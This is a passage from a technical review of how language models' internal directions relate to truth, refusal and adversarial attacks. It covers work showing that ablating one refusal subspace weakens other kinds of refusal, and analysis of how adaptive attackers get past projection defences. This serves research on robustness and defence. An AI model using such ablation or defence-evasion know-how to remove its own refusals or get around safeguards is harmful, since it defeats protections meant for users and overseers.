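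Removing any one of several directions can change a model's answer even if the answer depends on only one direction. Suppose a model answers "Yes" whenever the sum of two entries is above 4, and a true statement gives (3, 3). Removing either entry leaves a sum of 3, so the answer becomes "No". Removing any positive combination of the two also brings the sum down to 3 or less. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, although the answer depends only on the sum. The size of a cone therefore shows how many different interventions work, not how many separate representations of truth the model has.

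The geometry gives little further support for separate representations. In Gemma-2-9B, the first vector of each cone has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference between the class means, while the others have similarities of around 10⁻⁹. Unrelated directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.017 in magnitude, so the search must have forced the other vectors to be perpendicular to the mean difference. Also, since the models could answer only "Yes" or "No", some of the directions may control agreement rather than truth.

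The method also doesn't work for every property. Yu and colleagues found no meaningful cone for sentiment in film reviews, and for toxicity they couldn't find a valid single direction to start from. Removing one candidate made the output unintelligible. After they removed another, the model still declined to write toxic text, though less bluntly. This is compatible with *Projecting Out the Malice*, which made models without chat training less toxic, whereas Yu and colleagues were trying to make chat models more toxic.

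### Effects on other behaviours

If different behaviours share directions, removing the subspace for one should affect others. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, tested this in six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiment uses five kinds of request that a model might refuse: harmful, copyright-infringing, sexually explicit, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. For each kind they compared matched prompts that the model should refuse or comply with, and took the first two principal components of the differences as its subspace. They then removed one kind's subspace and measured the change in the others'

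log P(refuse) − log P(comply),

where the two probabilities are those of fixed labels for refusing and complying.

Removing one subspace often changed other kinds of refusal about as much as the kind it was associated with. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the subspaces for deceptive requests and policy violations had broad effects, while removing those for harmful and explicit requests mostly affected their own kinds of refusal. The overlap between two subspaces, measured by their average squared cosine, can't explain this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. Sharma and colleagues found that overlap indicates which pairs can affect each other but doesn't reliably predict by how much. Effects tended to be larger when the removed subspace lay close to the directions most correlated with the model's final decision.

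Suppose a model's decision depends only on the first coordinate of a vector, behaviour A lies along (1, 0) and behaviour B lies along (0.6, 0.8). Removing A's direction from a vector for B, such as (3, 4), reduces the first coordinate from 3 to 0, which eliminates the vector's effect on the decision. Removing B's direction from a vector for A, such as (5, 0), reduces the first coordinate only from 5 to 3.2. The effects differ, even though the overlap is 0.36 both ways, because A lies along the coordinate that determines the decision.

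Some of the interference comes from the design of the experiment. All five kinds of request involve the same choice between refusing and complying, so their subspaces share directions related to that choice. Sharma and colleagues excluded those directions when they measured overlap, but included them when they removed subspaces from the model. Removing the subspace for any one kind of request could therefore weaken refusal in general. Their measure also compares the probabilities of two fixed labels, which can shift without changing what the model would write. Anyone who removes a subspace to change one behaviour should still test the others in generated text, because the removal can affect them even when the subspaces overlap only slightly.

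## Whether attacks use the informative directions, and what defenders can do

No published study appears to have measured discriminative and adversarial subspaces in the same language model's word embeddings. The measurement itself would be straightforward. A researcher would take embeddings from film reviews, find k perpendicular unit vectors U that separate praise from complaint, find another k, called V, from the eigenvectors of the gradient matrix, and compute

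overlap = ‖UᵀV‖² / k,

where ‖UᵀV‖² is the sum of the squared entries of UᵀV. The overlap is 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space it averages 0.0024, so even an overlap of 0.1 would be far above chance. Without this measurement, any link between the two kinds of subspace is an inference from related experiments, most of them on the upper layers of text classifiers or on models that read images.

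### Why the directions can differ

A hypothetical classifier of film reviews takes two numbers as input. The first rises with praise and with emphatic writing, while the second rises only with emphatic writing. Favourable reviews average (0.5, 0) and hostile ones average (−0.5, 0). Within each class, each number has a variance of 1 and the correlation between them is 0.9, so the covariance matrix Σ is [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. The class means differ only along (1, 0), and the second number on its own is useless for telling the classes apart.

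Fisher's formula, w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), gives a multiple of (1, −0.9). This direction is about 42° from the class difference, since the cosine between them is 1/√1.81, or 0.74. The classifier subtracts most of the irrelevant variation in emphasis, as in the earlier example of truth and topic. Along w, the gap between the class means shrinks from 1 to 0.74, but the standard deviation within each class shrinks much more, from 1 to 0.32. Accuracy is 87%, compared with 69% for a classifier that uses only the first number.

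An attacker follows the classifier's weights rather than the class difference. The shortest perturbation that moves the average favourable review to the decision boundary has a length of 0.37. It lowers the first number by 0.28 and raises the second by 0.25, so about 45% of its squared length is in the second number, which is useless on its own. A perturbation along the class difference would need a length of 0.5. The attacker could also reach the boundary by raising only the second number, by 0.56.

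This attack lies exactly along Fisher's direction but 42° from the difference of means, so whether it uses "the discriminative direction" depends on which of the two the term refers to. An attack on a real language model could differ from both, because training may leave weight on coordinates that don't help with classification, and because a deep network has a different gradient at every input.

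### Predictive but fragile features

The direction (1, −0.9) predicts the class well, but a small push along it changes the classifier's answer. According to one account of adversarial examples, attacks generally exploit features like this. Zheng and colleagues trace this account to two 2019 papers, one by Tsipras and colleagues and the other, *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features*, by Ilyas and colleagues.

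Ilyas and colleagues used images to test whether adversarial perturbations contain information about the class they imitate. They altered pictures slightly so that a classifier mistook them for another class, such as a dog for a cat, and labelled them with that wrong class. They then trained a new classifier on these pictures. The pictures still looked like dogs to a person, but the new classifier learned to recognise many ordinary cats. The perturbations must therefore have contained real information about cats. For text, an equivalent test would be to train a classifier on attacked film reviews with the wrong labels and measure its accuracy on ordinary reviews.

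If this account is right, attacks use informative directions, though not necessarily ones that have large variance or that a person would recognise as meaningful. The account also implies a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. In the two-number example, the classifier that uses only the first number is harder to attack than the one that uses both, because the shortest perturbation from the class mean is 0.5 instead of 0.37, but it is right 69% of the time instead of 87%.

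A 2025 study by Kumano and colleagues, cited in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026), supports part of the account. After adversarial training, which is training on perturbed inputs, transformers relied more on robust features and stayed robust on new tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li, whom Zheng and colleagues cite, revised another part in 2021, concluding that adversarial training purifies complicated features rather than removing fragile ones. On that view, whether a feature is fragile can depend on the network.

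### Clean and adversarial subspaces

Zheng and colleagues propose instead that ordinary texts and adversarial perturbations occupy separate subspaces. Their study comes closest to a joint measurement, but it examines the single vector that BERT's top layer produces for a whole text, not word embeddings. They fine-tuned BERT to classify sentences from film reviews and attacked it by changing words. They then formed one matrix from the vectors of the original sentences, another from those of the attacked sentences, and a third from the differences between the two. They compared how quickly the singular values of each matrix fall, since a fast fall means that a few directions account for most of the matrix.

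The singular values fell faster for the original vectors and for the differences than for the attacked vectors. Zheng and colleagues infer that the original vectors and the differences lie in low-dimensional subspaces with little overlap, because adding two small subspaces gives a larger one only if they differ.

But the same pattern can appear when the subspaces overlap completely. Suppose the original vectors are (±10, ±1) and the sign of the first coordinate gives the class. An attack moves each vector by 11 along the first axis, just past the boundary at zero, so the attacked vectors are (∓1, ±1). The originals vary mainly along the first axis and the perturbations lie entirely along it, yet the attacked vectors vary equally along both axes. Word-replacement attacks usually stop once the prediction changes, so this case is plausible. Measuring the angles between the subspaces would have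 shown whether they overlap, but Zheng and colleagues report only the singular values.

Their projection test is better evidence. They projected attacked vectors onto the first p principal components of the original vectors and classified the result. Even with few components, accuracy on ordinary text stayed high and accuracy under attack improved, although some attacks still succeeded. Projecting onto the principal components of the attacked vectors did not improve accuracy under attack. In the example with (±10, ±1), projecting onto the first axis would not have corrected any predictions. Since projection did help in the experiment, part of what made the real perturbations work must have been outside the main subspace.

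A little algebra shows what the projection does. The final classifier is linear, so for two classes its decision depends on w · h, where h is the text's vector and w is the difference between the two classes' weights. If P is the projection, then

w · (Ph) = (Pw) · h.

Projecting the vector is therefore the same as removing the part of the classifier's weights that lies outside the subspace. The test suggests that BERT's classifier had some weight on directions along which ordinary reviews hardly vary, that attacks exploited this weight, and that the classifier did not need it.

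The last point doesn't necessarily hold elsewhere. In the two-number example, the first principal component accounts for 90% of the variance, and 98.5% of the attack's squared length lies outside it. Projecting onto that component would block the attack, but accuracy would fall from 87% to 61%. An attack can therefore lie mostly outside the main subspace and still use informative directions. BERT may have avoided this drop in accuracy because fine-tuning on sentiment had already separated the two classes along its leading components.

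*Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) proposes a defence for models that match images with text. Its theoretical analysis assumes that the feature space splits into a semantic subspace and a perpendicular "pseudo-robust" one, so any guarantee derived from this assumption isn't evidence that the split exists.

### Turning the projection into a defence

Zheng and colleagues also built a defence that learns the subspace during training. Before classification, one linear layer reduces the text's vector to a few numbers and a second expands them to the original size. The training loss has two extra terms. The first penalises the distance between the original and reconstructed vectors, so that the layers keep as much of the original as possible. The second penalises statistical dependence between the part the layers keep and the part they discard, to prevent traces of a perturbation from surviving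 in the kept part.

The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms until the prediction changes. IMDB contains long film reviews, AG News contains articles on four topics, and SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews.

| Training | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 5.3% | 14.7% | 6.1% |
| Adversarial training only | 34.7% | 33.2% | 29.4% |
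| Adversarial training and bottleneck | 41.3% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| Bottleneck and independence term | 45.5% | 41.0% | 36.4% |
| All three | 78.6% | 49.3% | 43.6% |

The full defence lowered accuracy on ordinary text by at most 0.9 percentage points on these datasets. It worked best with 5 to 10 dimensions. (For SST-2, the main results give 46.3% under attack instead of 43.6%.) On the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, it did worse than an existing method that trains only part of the network, reaching 34.1% compared with 47.2%.

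Judging by the table, the independence term seems to have contributed more than the bottleneck, although Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the bottleneck. Adding the bottleneck to adversarial training gained 6.6 points on IMDB and 4.1 on AG News, but lost 2.9 on SST-2. Adding the independence term then gained another 37.3, 12.0 and 17.1 points, respectively. Restricting the vectors to a small subspace evidently mattered less than how training shaped the contents of that subspace.

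### Directions that a layer nearly ignores

A third account concerns the network's weight matrices, each of which stretches some input directions and shrinks others. The right singular vectors of such a matrix W are perpendicular input directions, ordered by how much W stretches them, and W shrinks the lowest ones almost to zero. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) proposes that attacks move a model's internal vectors into these lowest directions, where the next step loses most of their content.

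This differs from the usual first-order picture of an attack. Suppose W multiplies the first of two coordinates by 10 and the second by 0.01. Adding a small amount to the second coordinate barely changes the output, so judged by the gradient it is a very poor attack direction. The attacker gains only by moving most of the vector into that coordinate. A vector of length 1 produces an output of length 10 if it lies along the first axis and 0.01 if it lies along the second.

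To test the idea, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues altered photographs and asked three models to describe them. Their attack searches for small pixel changes that increase the share of the internal vectors' squared length in the directions with the smallest singular values in selected layers. For LLaVA-1.5 and Gemma 3, it also makes the vectors as different as possible from the originals. The researchers compared the attack with six existing ones on 100 photographs, scoring how closely the new description matched the original in meaning.

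On Qwen2.5-VL, their attack lowered this score by 8–20% more than the strongest existing attack did. On LLaVA-1.5 the advantage was at most 7.5%, and on Gemma 3 it was at most 0.8%. Steering Qwen's vectors into the highest singular directions instead caused only minor damage. They also found that an existing attack that takes no account of singular directions moved the vectors towards the lowest ones in feed-forward layers, but not in attention layers.

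They attribute the differences between models to how many near-zero singular values each one has, and say Qwen has the most. Their own counts don't fit this explanation. The smallest singular value was below 0.001 in 27.7% of LLaVA's matrices, 24.9% of Qwen's and 12.2% of Gemma's, but Qwen was much easier to attack than LLaVA. These percentages also measure only how many matrices have at least one such value, not how many each matrix has.

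Comparing the highest and lowest directions would be more informative with a random subspace as a third condition, because moving a vector into any unfamiliar region might disrupt the model, whether or not the next layer shrinks it. The researchers also picked the layers that gave the strongest attack on a small validation set, so their method benefited from some tuning.

None of this work used word embeddings. The lowest singular directions here also differ from the low-variance directions discussed earlier, because they depend on a layer's weights rather than on how much ordinary vectors or the tokens' unembedding vectors vary. Evidence about them therefore doesn't establish where attacks lie relative to low-variance directions.

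### Interference between features

An attack could also exploit superposition, in which features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues propose that adversarial vulnerability comes from interference between these features. If so, changes to many features that seem unrelated to sentiment could together change the sentiment a model predicts.

Take 100 features that are perpendicular to one another but each have a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the sentiment direction. Changing each by 0.1 in the same sense moves the sentiment reading by

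100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5,

though no single change moves it by more than 0.005. The total perturbation has a length of 1. An attacker who could alter the vector freely would do better to push directly along the sentiment direction, which takes a length of only 0.5. The indirect route matters for someone who can only replace words and has to keep a review's apparent meaning. Synonyms leave the obvious sentiment words' meaning intact while shifting style, formality, topic and much else.

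Kozlowski and colleagues found this interference when they moved static embeddings along semantic directions. From their study of hidden states, Kozlowski and Boutyline conclude that the similarities between distinct features are large enough to affect a model's behaviour. No peer-reviewed study appears to have shown that attacks on language models work through this overlap. Showing this would require using the cosine similarities to predict which word replacements succeed, then checking the predictions against actual attacks.

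*Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar prediction for errors that occur without any attack. It computes one geometric measure from a model's representations of individual concepts and uses it to predict which combinations of concepts the model will handle badly. For example, if the directions for negation and irony overlap, a researcher might expect more errors on film reviews that contain both. Earlier methods needed the model's representations of the combinations themselves, whereas this one needs only those of the separate concepts. A summary on the Kempner Institute's page for the paper attributes the predicted failures to interference between salient features.

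The word "adversarial" in the title refers to the search for difficult cases, and the study involves no perturbed inputs. If the predictions are accurate, they are evidence that overlap between concepts is associated with ordinary errors. This would make the interference account of attacks more plausible but would not test it. As a reason for doubt, Lu, Zhang and colleagues note that work on compressed sensing, a method for recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a system can avoid catastrophic interference in realistic settings even when its features are not perpendicular. The harm from overlap therefore depends on how later layers read the features as well as on the angles between them.

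### Removing a component from each input

The defence by Zheng and colleagues keeps the leading components and discards the rest. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, do nearly the reverse. They take the final-layer vectors of all the tokens in one text, stack them as the rows of a matrix X, and find the top right singular vector v₁. They then remove it from every token:

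X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ.

Another step, which has no trained parameters, lets the tokens' vectors influence one another before the model averages them into a single vector for the text. Wang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tune the whole model with both steps included. They argue that a single dominant direction gives attackers a predictable target, and that spreading the vectors more evenly removes that target.

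On BERT, the method raised accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% on SST-2. It also did well on five other classification tasks, though accuracy without an attack usually fell by one to three percentage points. Training took 1.2 times as long as standard fine-tuning, compared with 3.3 times for one common form of adversarial training. Classification took 1.1 times as long.

Removing the component produced only a small part of the gain. The table shows results on SST-2 and on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases. The last row uses a faster, approximate calculation of v₁ that starts from random numbers.

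| Version | SST-2, ordinary | SST-2, attacked | MRPC, ordinary | MRPC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 92.1% | 6.3% | 84.4% | 2.3% |
| Component removal only | 91.7% | 10.3% | 84.1% | 7.8% |
| New averaging step only | 92.0% | 16.1% | 83.5% | 12.4% |
| Both, exact calculation | 90.9% | 24.5% | 75.8% | 3.9% |
| Both, random calculation | 90.9–91.8% | 30.4% | 82.2% | 17.2% |

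The averaging step alone did better than component removal alone on both tasks. On MRPC, computing the dominant direction exactly eliminated most of the benefit and lowered ordinary accuracy by almost nine points. If that direction were the attackers' main target, the exact computation should have worked at least as well. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that the randomness makes the model regularise itself and makes attacks harder to construct. If so, some of the measured robustness comes from noise in the model's answers, which an attacker could reduce by submitting each candidate text several times and averaging the scores.

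The method helped less on Qwen2.5, a more recent model that generates text. Removing one component raised accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2 from 5.7% to 9.1% but did not help against two other attacks. Removing three raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%. Removing five raised it to 13.7% but lowered accuracy without an attack from 93.5% to 87.6%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that perturbations in such models span several components. All the models they tested had fewer than a billion parameters.

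Keeping the leading components and removing the first one can both work as defences, because the two methods compute components from different data. Zheng and colleagues compare whole texts with one another, so their leading components can reflect the difference between praise and complaint. Wang, Xiao and colleagues compare the tokens within one text, without first subtracting the tokens' average. If the tokens' vectors all point in roughly the same direction, v₁ is close to that average, and removing it mostly deletes what the tokens have in common. Both groups also trained the network with the operation in place, so training could have shifted useful information into the components that the operation keeps. The success of either defence is therefore weak evidence about where the perturbations lay in the original model.

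The two sets of figures don't show which new defence is better either. Both groups tested FreeLB, an existing form of adversarial training, on BERT with SST-2 and TextFooler. Zheng and colleagues report 29.4% accuracy under attack, and Wang, Xiao and colleagues report 10.8%. These two results for the same method differ by more than the results for the two new defences do.

### Evening out the embedding matrix

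Fu and Wang study continuous adversarial training, which adds the most damaging perturbation of length at most ε to the word embeddings of a training text and trains the model to respond properly despite it. This takes much less computation than searching for damaging words. They ask why training on vectors that match no real tokens should protect a model against attacks made of real text.

They answer the question for a simplified transformer, with linear attention and an embedding matrix, that learns linear regression from N examples in its prompt. An attacker may move M of these examples by up to ρ each. After adversarial training on embeddings, the model's expected error under attack is at most on the order of

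(1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant, where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix and σ_min is the smallest of them. A larger ε reduces the bound if the singular values stay the same, so perturbing embeddings during training can protect against changes to the input itself.

The bound also favours singular values that are neither very large nor very small. With two singular values of 2 and 0.5 and a negligible ε, the fraction is about 257. With two values of 1, it is 2. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the training loss,

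β Σ(σᵢ − σ̄)²,

where σ̄ is the average singular value and β sets the strength of the penalty. It pushes the embedding matrix to treat all directions more equally, so this defence doesn't look for an adversarial subspace to remove. A low upper bound doesn't guarantee a low error, though, and a regression model with linear attention is a long way from a language model.

Fu and Wang tested the penalty on six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary continuous adversarial training, two models gave much more useful answers to normal requests but were slightly less robust. Two others became more robust, with slightly less useful answers. One Llama model scored about a third lower on a measure of usefulness, with no consistent gain in robustness. Training took 9–36% longer.

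These differences may not come from the penalty, because Fu and Wang also weighted the adversarial part of the loss differently, at 0.5 in the ordinary method and 0.1 in theirs. A lower weight on robustness should by itself preserve more usefulness, and the two models with the largest gains did preserve more. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect. A run with the weight at 0.1 and no penalty would show how much the singular values matter.

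### Perturbing a layer of low intrinsic dimension

Adversarial training makes image classifiers more robust but less accurate on ordinary images, while models like BERT lose little accuracy but gain limited robustness. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, explain this difference with the idea that ordinary data lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the full space. Training on perturbations that leave the surface improves robustness, and training on those that stay on it improves performance on ordinary data.

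A layer's intrinsic dimension affects whether an attack moves vectors along the surface or off it. If the vectors in a 768-dimensional layer vary in only 20 independent ways, a random perturbation has on average only 20/768, or 2.6%, of its squared length along the surface. Even a deliberate search for damaging perturbations has many more directions available off the surface than along it. Altinisik and colleagues find that image models and text-generating models have low intrinsic dimension in their early layers, whereas models like BERT have it in their later ones. Perturbing BERT's input, as adversarial training usually does, would therefore produce too few of the off-surface perturbations that improve robustness.

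Their method perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension instead. In the 2024 version of the paper, they explain that this also saves time, because the search for a perturbation only passes through that layer and the ones after it. In a 12-layer model perturbed at layer 10, each step of the search involves 3 layers instead of 12. Updating the weights still involves the whole network, so the overall saving is smaller. Altinisik and colleagues report a 25–33% reduction in computing time, with better robustness and similar ordinary accuracy on tasks that include sentiment classification.

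This account resembles that of Zheng and colleagues, but with a curved surface instead of a flat subspace, and it leaves the same question open. In the two-number example, ordinary reviews spread mainly along (1, 1), and the classifier's direction is almost perpendicular to that line. The attack moves along the classifier's direction, which is the most informative one, and so leaves the region where reviews normally lie.

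### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against an attack designed specifically to defeat it. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that later evaluations have shown most newly proposed defences to be flawed, often using existing standard attacks.

The two-number classifier shows how this can happen with a projection. Suppose the defender keeps only the first principal component, which runs roughly along (1, 0.87). This lowers accuracy by 26 points. The old attack now fails because it moves the average favourable review only from 0.38 to 0.33 along this component, and the boundary is at 0. But an attacker who knows about the projection can push along the component itself. That takes a perturbation of length 0.38, compared with 0.37 for the shortest successful perturbation from the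 same point before the defence, so the projection adds almost no protection against this attacker.

This shows that results from attacks designed for undefended models can't settle whether projection defences work. The defences might still work on real models, where the kept subspace might have much wider gaps between classes. Zheng and colleagues used three standard attacks on text classifiers. These attacks query the defended model and keep the word changes that lower its confidence, so they respond to the defence's outputs, but they were not designed to search within the kept subspace. Wang, Xiao and colleagues also used three standard attacks, all published before 2021, none of which averages over the randomness in the model's answers. Fu and Wang used six existing attacks and report none tailored to their penalty.

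An attacker with access to the weights can compute gradients through any of these additions, or through a separate filter that reads hidden states, such as the one Saglam and colleagues trained. A fair test would therefore recompute the attack with the defence in place, average over any randomness, and report the shortest successful perturbation with and without the defence. Replacing words changes the vectors in large jumps, so a test on text would instead report how many words an attacker has to change when choosing them to defeat the defence.
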